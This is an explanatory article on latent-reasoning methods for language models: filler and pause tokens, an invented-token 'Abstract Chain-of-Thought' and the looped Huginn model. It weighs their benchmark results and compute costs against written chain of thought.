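# Latent-reasoning language models and whether any outperform chain of thought

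## Chain of thought, latent reasoning and what outperforming would mean

In latent reasoning, a language model does some or all of its intermediate work on a problem in internal vectors instead of text. The established method is chain of thought (CoT), in which the model writes its intermediate steps in words, reads them back as part of its input, and then answers. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Peng and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 among the leading systems that use CoT.

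CoT is slow because a hard problem can take thousands of tokens. Many of them are words like "so" and "the", which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reasoning Beyond Language* as necessary for grammar but not for the reasoning. Each word also passes on very little of what the model computed to produce it. Latent reasoning is an attempt to avoid both problems, but people cannot read it. Long chains of latent reasoning are informally called "neuralese". Whether any latent method outperforms CoT depends heavily on which version of CoT it is compared with.

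### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text that software has split into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at that position.

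A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. Research papers use the term for all of these vectors, but Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* uses it only for the last one. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The computation from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model then appends the new token to the text and runs another pass.

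Reasoning depends on which hidden states can reach which layers. The model caches intermediate results from earlier positions, and attention can read them. But layer 10 at a new position can read only what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, not what layer 20 produced. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call these cached results "depth-frozen", meaning that they remain available but can only move upwards through the layers. The only route from the top layer back to the bottom is the token the model has just written.

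### Why writing steps down helps

When someone repeatedly swaps cups in a row of five, each new arrangement depends on the one before it. A model that has to answer immediately has the same number of layers to work through a hundred swaps as it has for three.

Serial depth is the longest chain of operations, each depending on the previous one's result, that a model performs between two written tokens. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, estimates it at about 470 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model with 94 layers and about five operations per layer. If the model writes down the arrangement of the cups after every swap, each written token is fed back into the first layer and goes through another 470 or so operations. Each pass is still the same depth, but it builds on the ones before it, so a hundred written tokens make a chain of about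 47,000 operations.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this intuition formally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without CoT, a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. With T written steps, and an embedding size that grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, the model still can't solve problems outside AC⁰.

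They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of these, composing permutations (the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, seem to need serial work. On those three, a transformer without CoT either needed great depth or failed, while one with CoT succeeded once it had a few layers. The fourth task, modular addition, splits into parts that run in parallel, and in theory a shallow transformer can already compute it. All of these theorems concern what some setting of the weights can compute, and they do not guarantee that training will find that setting.

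None of this favours words over vectors. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) states that a model that feeds its output back to itself carries signals from its deep layers to its shallow ones, whether the output is language or a vector. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give a formula that covers both cases. For a model with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the serial depth between readable tokens grows as L(log T + log D). If unreadable latent steps replace the written ones, that expression is multiplied by the number of latent steps.

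For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the calculated upper bound is 11,662 operations at full context length. This figure is much larger than 470 because it counts elementary operations on at most two numbers. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the bound. A thousand latent steps would multiply it by about a thousand.

Latent and written steps both supply serial depth, so any accuracy advantage for latent steps has to come from something else.

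### How much one step can carry

The advantage usually proposed for latent reasoning is bandwidth. A token from a vocabulary of N carries at most log₂ N bits, which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. It normally carries much less, since the model is often nearly certain of the next word. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers in FP16, which uses 16 bits per number, holds 40,960 bits, almost 2,500 times the token's maximum. Zhu and colleagues get about 2,700 because they allow 15 bits for a token, which corresponds to a vocabulary of about 33,000.

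The ratio looks smaller over a whole solution. About 2,500 tokens of CoT have the same raw capacity as one such hidden state, and long reasoning traces often exceed that length.

The 40,960 bits measure storage capacity, not useful information. Much of what fills them may be redundant, or may matter only for choosing the word that the model has just chosen. One objection in *13 Arguments* is that tokens may sort the vector space into the distinctions that matter, and that a clean input lets the early layers specialise instead of sifting through leftover information. Li and colleagues' theorem shows that one token at a time is enough to simulate any circuit, given enough tokens, so a narrow channel requires extra steps but doesn't put any of these problems out of reach. The next position can also use attention to read information from the cache.

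The best evidence on this comes from *Attention Latent Feedback*, in which Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed one hidden state from each position into the next and varied only the block (a pair of sublayers, attention plus feed-forward) that supplied it. Every version had the same parameter count, compute and vector size, and so the same nominal bandwidth. In one of the two models they tried, block 7 of 8 did better than the final block, and in the other, block 8 of 10 did. The shallowest blocks did clearly worse than the final one. They suggest that the final state may be too specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position receives anyway. The differences were small (about 0.004 nats of prediction loss) and each result came from a single run, but the direction agreed across both models.

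Where the vector enters the model also matters. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) added feedback to a pretrained 4.2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Loss improved when they carried the previous token's final state in a separate stream and let training determine how much each layer used it. Passing the state through a learned map into the ordinary input gave only a fifth of that improvement. They think this is because the bottom layer of a pretrained network is trained to take word embeddings as input, and anything added there competes with the embedding.

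The bandwidth argument therefore shows that latent steps could do better than written ones, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model does.

### The price in parallel training

During training, a transformer with 32 layers processes a 4,096-token text in 32 sequential layer steps. The text already exists, so the model does not have to finish position 1 before it starts on position 2. All 4,096 positions go through layer 1 together, then through layer 2, and so on. Each step is a large block of arithmetic, which graphics processors do well.

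If the model runs through its layers four times before predicting, the chain grows to 4 × 32 = 128 layer steps and the arithmetic roughly quadruples. The positions are still processed in parallel, so the processor still works on large blocks.

Feeding each position's final hidden state into the first layer of the next position forces the model to process positions one at a time. Position 2 cannot start until position 1 has passed through all 32 layers, so the text now takes 4,096 sequential passes, or 131,072 layer steps. The total amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but each pass does too little of it to keep the processor busy.

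Recurrent neural networks, the sequence models that transformers displaced, have the same weakness. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), their hidden states must be computed in order even when the whole text is available. Avoiding this probably means giving up some computational power. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, according to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), fixed-depth transformers and the recurrent models that do train in parallel belong to weaker computational classes than general recurrent networks can attain.

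When a model trains on written CoT, the worked solutions already contain the intermediate steps, so it can process all positions in parallel. The steps run serially only at generation time, when the model has to produce tokens one after another anyway. Latent steps have no ready-made targets, because there is no dataset of correct hidden states for a model to copy, and this is a large part of why CoT is hard to beat.

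Wang and colleagues approximate the sequential computation by running an ordinary parallel pass, shifting all the final hidden states one position to the right, and feeding them into a second parallel pass, then sometimes a third. Three passes through 32 layers take 96 sequential steps instead of 131,072. But after three passes a hidden state has influenced only the next two positions, while during generation the loop runs for thousands of positions. When they trained with only one and two passes, the loop became unstable beyond the depth used in training. Adding a third pass on just 3% of batches fixed this, for reasons that remain unclear. Their one-billion-parameter models matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens.

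Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, used a related scheme that takes about twice the ideal training compute per token. Even with the extra compute counted against it, their model predicted text better than a standard transformer at 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters.

But an approximation that seems to work in training can fail when the model is used. Cai and colleagues compared eight training recipes for their feedback model. The recipe with the lowest validation loss, the usual measure for choosing between recipes, produced a model no more accurate than the standard one when it generated text step by step.

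### Where the research directions fall

The main families of latent reasoning differ in how much information they pass from one step to the next and how much parallel training they give up to do so.

| Direction | What a step passes on | Sequential layer steps in training (32 layers, 4,096 positions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | One written token | 32 |
| Fixed wordless tokens | Extra positions for attention to read | 32 |
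| Looped layers, four loops | The hidden state, to lower layers at the same position | 128 |
| Soft tokens | A probability-weighted average of word embeddings | Up to 131,072 if the model trains on its own mixtures |
| Hidden-state feedback | A full hidden state, to the next position | 131,072 if exact; 96 with three parallel passes |

Wordless tokens, such as a repeated pause marker, take the least compute to train. They let the model compute at more positions in parallel without lengthening the serial chain of computation. Looped transformers lengthen that chain by running layers repeatedly. The best-known example, Huginn, repeats its middle layers. Soft tokens represent several candidate words at once, but they are limited to blends of the existing vocabulary. Hidden-state feedback, which Coconut popularized, carries the most information. Its number of sequential steps depends on how many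 positions use feedback, so a method with six latent steps per problem needs far fewer than the full 131,072.

Costa-jussà and colleagues (2024) introduced Large Concept Models, which predict a vector for the next sentence instead of predicting the next token. No known test compares a Large Concept Model with CoT, although *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) later applied sentence vectors to reasoning.

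### The shared benchmarks

Most comparisons use a handful of mathematics tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. GSM8K-Aug is a much larger, machine-generated training set in the same style, often with each solution reduced to equations. Models trained on it are usually still tested on GSM8K itself. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

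GSM8K and MATH-500 are saturated for current models that write out their reasoning. Cai and colleagues' plain 4.2-billion-parameter baseline model already scores above 90% on both, so a one-point gain from a latent method shows very little. GSM8K is still useful for comparing very small models and systems that answer without visible reasoning, and latent-reasoning papers mostly use it for these.

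AIME leaves more room for improvement for models with a few billion parameters, though the largest commercial models now come close to full marks even on this test. However, a year's two papers contain only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a single run would provide almost no evidence about a five-point difference. Partly for this reason, Cai and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem. They also reported standard errors.

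### Which chain of thought?

"Better than CoT" can refer to three quite different opponents, and some papers claim success against something that is not CoT at all.

The no-CoT baseline is the same model answering immediately, and comparing against it shows whether the latent steps do anything. The short-CoT baseline is a model fine-tuned on brief worked solutions, usually a few dozen tokens long, and is the standard comparison in work on GSM8K-Aug. The long-CoT baseline is a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason as strong systems do in practice, by writing thousands of tokens in which it can try an approach, check it and start again.

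Here is an invented example, with one latent method and 100 word problems:

| System | Forward passes per problem | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No CoT | 1 | 20 |
| Six latent steps | 7 | 44 |
| Short CoT, 30 tokens | 31 | 44 |
| Long CoT, 3,000 tokens | 3,001 | 92 |

An abstract may have room for only one of the three accurate claims this table supports: that latent reasoning more than doubles accuracy, that it matches CoT with under a quarter of the passes, and that it trails CoT by 48 points.

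Published results show the same pattern. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their feedback model on reasoning traces in which filler tokens replaced part of each trace, then tested it on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. It scored 21% when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The gain vanished when they set the carried state to zero, and a standard model with the same training did not improve with filler tokens. These results are good evidence of computation in the hidden state. However, 40% is less than half the score that a standard model of the same size reaches when it is fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning traces and writes down its steps.

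### Matching the resources

The chain-of-thought baseline also needs comparable resources. A matched comparison equalizes parameters, training data, training compute, inference compute or time, but matching one does not necessarily match the others. A looped model can have as many parameters as a standard one but use four times the compute on every token. A latent method can use a tenth of the tokens but save less than a tenth of the time if each step is slow enough.

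*The Temporal Residual* shows in its main experiment how much it matters whether models are compared at equal data or equal compute. The feedback model writes out its reasoning and uses the carried state (2,752 extra parameters) alongside the text. With the same data and number of training steps, it beat the standard model by 7 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AIME 2025. But each training token took about 2.9 times as much compute, so matching the data favoured the feedback model. Cai and colleagues then compared a feedback model fine-tuned on 0.5 billion tokens with a standard model fine-tuned on 2 billion, which gave the standard model 1.4 times the compute. The feedback model still led by 3.6 points, give or take 1.1, on a pool of problems from AIME and the AMC, an easier contest in the same series. On the broader suite, which includes GSM8K and MATH-500, its 1.5-point lead disappeared once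 compute was equal.

A third way to compare the models is by the time they take. The feedback model generates tokens at 66 to 86% of the standard model's speed, depending on how many requests it serves at once, and its AIME solutions are 9% shorter, so each solution should take 6 to 38% longer to produce. Nobody has shown what the standard model would score if it spent that extra time on more reasoning.

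This result also shows that "outperform" can mean either that adding a latent channel improves written reasoning or that latent reasoning works better in place of the written steps. Adding a latent channel beat written reasoning alone on hard problems, in one model family at 4.2 billion parameters. When latent reasoning replaced the written steps, the same architecture scored 40% on a test that models with written reasoning almost completely solve. A convincing case for replacement would be a latent model that beats a long-CoT version of the same base model, at equal compute or time, on problems that neither already solves. Matching the CoT model's accuracy with clearly less compute or time would also count, if the CoT model had been given the chance to shorten its reasoning.

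## Pause, filler and invented tokens: silent steps in ordinary transformers

The simplest form of latent reasoning leaves the transformer unchanged and adds meaningless tokens to the sequence. If fifty dots separate a question from its answer, the model gets fifty more positions, each with a hidden state at every layer, and the answer position can attend to all of them.

The dots add parallel computation but not sequential depth. They stay the same whatever the model computes, so it can process all fifty at once, and the longest chain of sequential computation in a 60-layer model is still 60 layers. Fifty tokens that the model chooses itself make a chain of about 3,000 layers, as fifty written words would.

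The chosen tokens don't have to be words. If a model picks one of 64 invented symbols at each step, each pick can carry up to six bits of a result forward for the next step to build on. With only one symbol, the model has nothing to pick, so the symbols are equivalent to filler dots.

Theory supports this distinction. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that, with constant numerical precision, a polynomial number of filler tokens lets fixed-depth transformers solve everything in AC⁰, which they can't do without them. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the class becomes TC⁰, which also allows gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) also arrives at TC⁰, and describes padding as setting the width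 of a computation and looping as setting its depth. Most complexity theorists believe that tracking an arbitrarily long series of cup swaps lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no polynomial number of filler tokens will let a fixed-depth transformer do it.

### Pause tokens and dots, 2023–2024

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, were among the first to train a language model to use such tokens. They inserted a new pause token at random positions making up 10% of each pretraining text. The model never had to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned it for each downstream task with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

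Goyal and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model with pauses beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 8.5%, but that gain disappeared with 50 pauses instead of 10. When they introduced pauses only at fine-tuning, fewer tasks improved and GSM8K accuracy fell. All these comparisons were with a model that answered immediately, without CoT. They note that CoT has the advantage in computational depth.

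In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a task on which dots could match written steps. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of digit strings and has to determine whether any three add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. Each dot can add one pair of strings without waiting for the other dots, and the next layer can check whether a third string cancels the sum.

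"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a small Llama model with four layers and 34 million parameters. On the first task, with lists of 12 items, the model scored 66% when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100% with either filler dots or a written chain of thought. On a second task, counting pairs that cancel after a scrambling step, it scored 79% with no intermediate tokens, 94% with filler dots and 95% with written steps.

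So filler can match a short CoT, but the model had to learn to use it from CoT examples. Half the training examples contained written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, so that each dot corresponded to part of a written solution. Models trained only on dots scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than with no dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as human working usually does. In eight of nine training runs, nothing learned from these solutions transferred to the dots. They also noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, and suggested that ordinary text might not provide suitable training.

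### What recent models do without writing

Later models can use filler without special training, and they can also do a fair amount of reasoning with no extra tokens. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) tested 18 models with prompts of the form "if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, answer in German; otherwise answer in English". The language of the first token was the answer, so the model had to solve the puzzle before producing it. GPT-4.5 did best, at about 75%. Hagendorff and Fabi could not rule out that some models relied on surface cues.

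*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this goes on the usual mathematics benchmarks. Liu and colleagues took models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, cut the written trace short at various points and had the models answer. On grade-school problems in English and other well-resourced languages, the models got about 20% right with no trace at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that CoT mainly reveals an answer the model has already computed. That seems too strong, since the other 80% did need at least some of the trace, and they also found signs of partial memorization. The effect almost vanished on AIME. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to correct answers produced before the answer appears in the trace, the 32-billion-parameter model in English scored 0.53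 on the grade-school problems and 0.06 on AIME.

Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2025 that adding filler or repeating the problem could raise such no-CoT scores in frontier models. Repetition may also help because a transformer reads left to right, so it has access to the whole question when it processes even the first words of the second copy. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports Greenblatt's finding that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

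Brauer and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models, whose internals they could inspect. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and included a few examples in the same format.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall one fact, add a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts, add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
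| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Recall a name, give one of its letters | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

An example of the last task is "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?" The model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. This serial chain is short enough to fit within DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers, so extra positions can help without adding serial depth.

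The hidden states are also consistent with dots adding only width. Brauer and colleagues examined them with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Without filler, the intermediate numbers appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but spread over the dots. When the model wrote its steps out, each number appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues note that this is a visual comparison on one task.

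They also checked that the model uses the information stored at the dots. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the cached results at 100 dots from one question into the other. The first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the second question's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The gains from filler vary a lot between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models gained most, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on multiplication, where its accuracy rose from 98.5% without filler to 100% with it. Some providers don't let a tester write the beginning of the model's reply, which may have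 skewed the results for their models.

All of these gains are relative to no CoT, on questions that are easy with written steps. For example, a model asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon should almost never get it wrong if it can first write "74 + 6". With filler, DeepSeek V3 scored 24% on questions of this type.

### Abstract Chain-of-Thought: an invented vocabulary

In *Thinking Without Words* (April 2026), IBM researchers Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo added 64 new tokens with no meaning in any language to a model's vocabulary. They trained the model to write up to 128 of these tokens, which it chooses itself, before its response. They call this Abstract Chain-of-Thought.

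The new tokens start out with random embeddings, so the model first has to learn to put something into them. Ramji and colleagues did this in three rounds, each with two phases:

- In the first phase the model sees the problem, a written chain of thought, a row of invented tokens and the answer, in that order. The invented tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but the answer can't. Whatever the answer gains from the reasoning has to come through the hidden states at the invented tokens. These tokens are random in the first round, and the model picks them in later rounds.
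- In the second phase the written reasoning is gone. The model generates invented tokens from the problem alone, and trains on those tokens followed by the correct answer.

The last training stage is reinforcement learning. The model samples several sequences of invented tokens, each with a response. A second language model scores the responses from 0 to 10, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning left Qwen3-8B at 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its starting score.

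The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The written-CoT model was fine-tuned on reasoning traces and then trained with reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several documents, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

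| Benchmark | Original model | Written CoT | Abstract CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 (1,205) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| AlpacaEval | 52.4 (322) | 58.4 (496) | 60.8 (225) |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 (527) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.9 (767) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 (3,981) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |

On MATH-500, the invented tokens lower the score by 1.8 points and shorten the output by a factor of 11.6. Ramji and colleagues describe this as a saving in reasoning tokens, although the counts in the table include the response. The shorter output still saves computation, since an invented token takes one forward pass like any other. Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern, scoring 94.6% with invented tokens and 95.0% without them, with 11 times fewer tokens. Abstract CoT scores slightly higher on AlpacaEval and HotpotQA, and one point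 lower on GPQA-Diamond with about an eighth of the tokens.

On AIME, by contrast, at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be invented ones, so at least 96% of the output is ordinary text, and the model is presumably still working the problem out in words. The scores are also too close to rank the methods. They appear to come from three runs over 30 problems. If so, written CoT got one more answer right out of 90 than abstract CoT, which got one more than the original model.

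It is not obvious which kind of baseline this method has matched. The original model writes 1,205 tokens on a MATH-500 problem, so it is reasoning in its response and is not a true no-CoT baseline. The written-CoT model is closer to a long-CoT baseline, but a weak one, because Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen3's own thinking mode and so excluded the long reasoning its developers had trained into it.

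There is fairly good evidence that the choice of tokens matters, and that the row of 128 tokens does more than the same number of filler dots would. Shuffling the row lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the original model's level. Ramji and colleagues also repeated the training with vocabularies of 1 to 512 tokens. The HotpotQA score rose almost steadily as the vocabulary grew from one token, which amounts to a pause token, to 64, and then declined.

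The model may not need an invented vocabulary to be this brief. Ramji and colleagues also tested stepwise internalization, an older method that uses no new tokens; it trains on written solutions and removes the steps a few at a time. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, while abstract CoT after the warm-up alone scored 88.0% with 173. On the other three models, the warm-up version was ahead twice and behind once, never by more than two points. Abstract CoT took a clear lead only after reinforcement learning, which the stepwise models didn't get. No written-CoT model in the comparison was rewarded for brevity, either. Until someone runs those two controls, the training may account for more of the savings than the invented tokens do.

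## Huginn: a model that repeats its middle layers

A looped transformer passes each token's hidden state through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. This lengthens the chain of computation without adding text, whereas filler dots let the model compute at more positions but don't lengthen the chain. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, the first looped language model with billions of parameters, named after a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought". Interest in the design has grown since, partly because OpenAI reportedly uses layer repetition in GPT-6 Astra.

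### One token's path through the layers

Huginn has only eight layers, in three groups. Two opening layers (the "prelude") turn the text's embeddings into a vector e at each position. Four middle layers form the core, which repeats. Two closing layers (the "coda") turn the core's last output into probabilities for the next token. For r loops, the whole computation is:

- e = P(x), where x is the text so far and P is the opening layers
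- s₀ = random noise
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r, where R is the core
- p = C(s_r), where C is the closing layers and p the probabilities

On each loop, the core receives two vectors per position: its own previous output and e. A learned matrix compresses the pair into one vector of the model's normal width, 5,280 numbers. The four layers then run as in any transformer, including attention.

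The core starts from noise and receives e again on every loop because Geiping and colleagues wanted it to reach the same result from any starting noise. If it received e only at the start, its result would depend on the starting point. They compare the process to gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary guess and needs the data at every step to compute each update. When they ran the trained model from several starting states, its hidden states followed similar paths.

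With r loops, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 8 layers at one loop, 132 at 32 loops and 260 at 64. It has 3.5 billion parameters regardless of the number of loops, but each loop adds computation. The core holds about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 loops require roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model, and 64 loops require nearly twice that.

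### Training with a random number of loops

Geiping and colleagues drew a new number of loops, r, for each small batch of text, because a model always trained with 32 loops might work only with 32. They first drew τ from a normal distribution with mean log 32 − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then set r to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ. The average is about 33, but most draws are lower and a few are much higher.

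Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, works backwards through the entire computation to find how each weight contributed to the error. It requires storing intermediate results from every layer, so a batch with 80 loops would need far more memory than one with 10. Geiping and colleagues used truncated backpropagation, which goes back through only the last eight loops. Earlier loops still run, but the training signal doesn't reach them. The opening layers do get a signal on every batch, because their output e enters each of the last eight loops directly.

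Because of this truncation, training doesn't directly reward computing a partial result in loop 3 that is needed only in loop 30, although the last eight loops do train the same weights. Geiping and colleagues note that truncation can be seen as approximating training for a fixed point, a state that further loops leave unchanged. That isn't obviously the same as training for a sequence of reasoning steps.

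Huginn's first two large training runs failed. In one, the hidden states became nearly identical at every position, so the model predicted the same thing everywhere. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32. Extra normalization around each layer and a lower learning rate fixed both problems in the third run.

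That run processed about 800 billion tokens of public data, including a large share of code and mathematics and some instruction examples. It used 4,096 graphics processors on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. At the reported 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second, the run would take eight or nine days. It used about as much compute as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. Geiping and colleagues had only enough compute for one full run, and they did not lower the learning rate at the end, a step that usually improves a model.

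### What more loops buy

Users can choose how many loops Huginn runs without retraining it. The table gives accuracy in percent on five multiple-choice tests. ARC has an easy and a harder set of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, MMLU covers academic subjects, and SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts. Guessing scores 25% on all five. The speeds come from a simple implementation on one graphics card.

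| Loops | Effective layers | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | SciQ | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 | not reported |
| 4 | 20 | 49.1 | 28.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 | 80.0 | 1,327 |
| 8 | 36 | 65.1 | 35.2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 92.1 | 726 |
| 16 | 68 | 69.5 | 37.7 | 64.7 | 31.3 | 93.9 | 380 |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 93.5 | 201 |

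Going from 16 loops to 32 halves the speed and adds at most 0.6 points on any of these tests. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stays between 37% and 38% from 32 loops to 1,024, or 4,100 effective layers, so the extra 3,968 layers neither harm nor measurably improve accuracy.

The number of loops at which Huginn's accuracy levels off depends on the task and the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, it levels off at 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contains only the question, about 20 with one solved example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. So the loops seem to help the model use material in its context.

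GSM8K scores improve the most with more loops. With one loop Huginn scores 0%, and with 32 it scores 42.1% under lenient scoring, which accepts the right number in any format. A version that averages the weights of 75 late checkpoints reaches 46.9% at 32 loops and 47.2% at 64. In all these runs the model also writes out its working and loops on every token, so the scores measure the combined effect of looping and CoT.

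Huginn's score of zero at one loop somewhat exaggerates what looping adds, because the model rarely trained with so few loops. On ARC-Easy, Huginn gets 35% at one loop, while an ordinary eight-layer model trained on a fraction of the same data gets 46%.

Geiping and colleagues also tried letting each token stop looping once its predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing. This lowered the GSM8K score by about two points. On average, Huginn stopped 3.5 loops earlier on high-school mathematics than on moral scenarios, so the number of loops does not depend only on how much calculation a question requires. In another variation, each token's loop started from the previous token's final state instead of noise. This removed one or two loops per token without changing GSM8K accuracy.

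### Comparison with ordinary models

Geiping and colleagues trained the ordinary eight-layer model as a control, with the same parameter count and data as Huginn but a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, the control scored 2.2% on GSM8K and Huginn scored 10.2%. On ARC-Challenge, the control scored 27.0% and Huginn scored 29.2%. Looping helps a model of fixed size. But if training Huginn takes as much compute as training a 32-billion-parameter model, it used around nine times as much compute as the control, and this experiment can't show whether looping was a good use of that compute.

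Comparisons with published models are rougher. OLMo is a series of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia is an older open series. The GSM8K scores in the table are for answers with written steps, scored leniently.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 42.1 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
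| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.8 | 32.5 | 25.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 7.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 66.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, early version | 32 billion | 0.8 trillion | 32.4 | 54.7 | 59.5 |

The bottom row is the most informative because that model used about as many training tokens and as much training compute as Huginn. Huginn leads by ten points on GSM8K and trails by 28 on MMLU, which requires far more stored knowledge. That pattern would make sense if loops helped with reasoning and parameters helped with recall. Huginn also gains 11 points on OpenBookQA, a science test, when the prompt includes a relevant fact, which suggests that missing knowledge caused some of its errors.

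However, the training data could explain much of Huginn's lead on GSM8K. Geiping and colleagues chose a mixture rich in mathematics and code, and they had no compute left to test other mixtures. OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on newer and more carefully selected data, scores higher than Huginn on every benchmark in the table. Separating the effect of looping from the effects of data and size requires controlled experiments at larger scale, which later projects such as Ouro attempted.

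### Loops in place of written steps

Geiping and colleagues did not compare repeating the middle layers with written reasoning at equal inference compute. They list that comparison as future work, along with training an ordinary model on the same compute budget.

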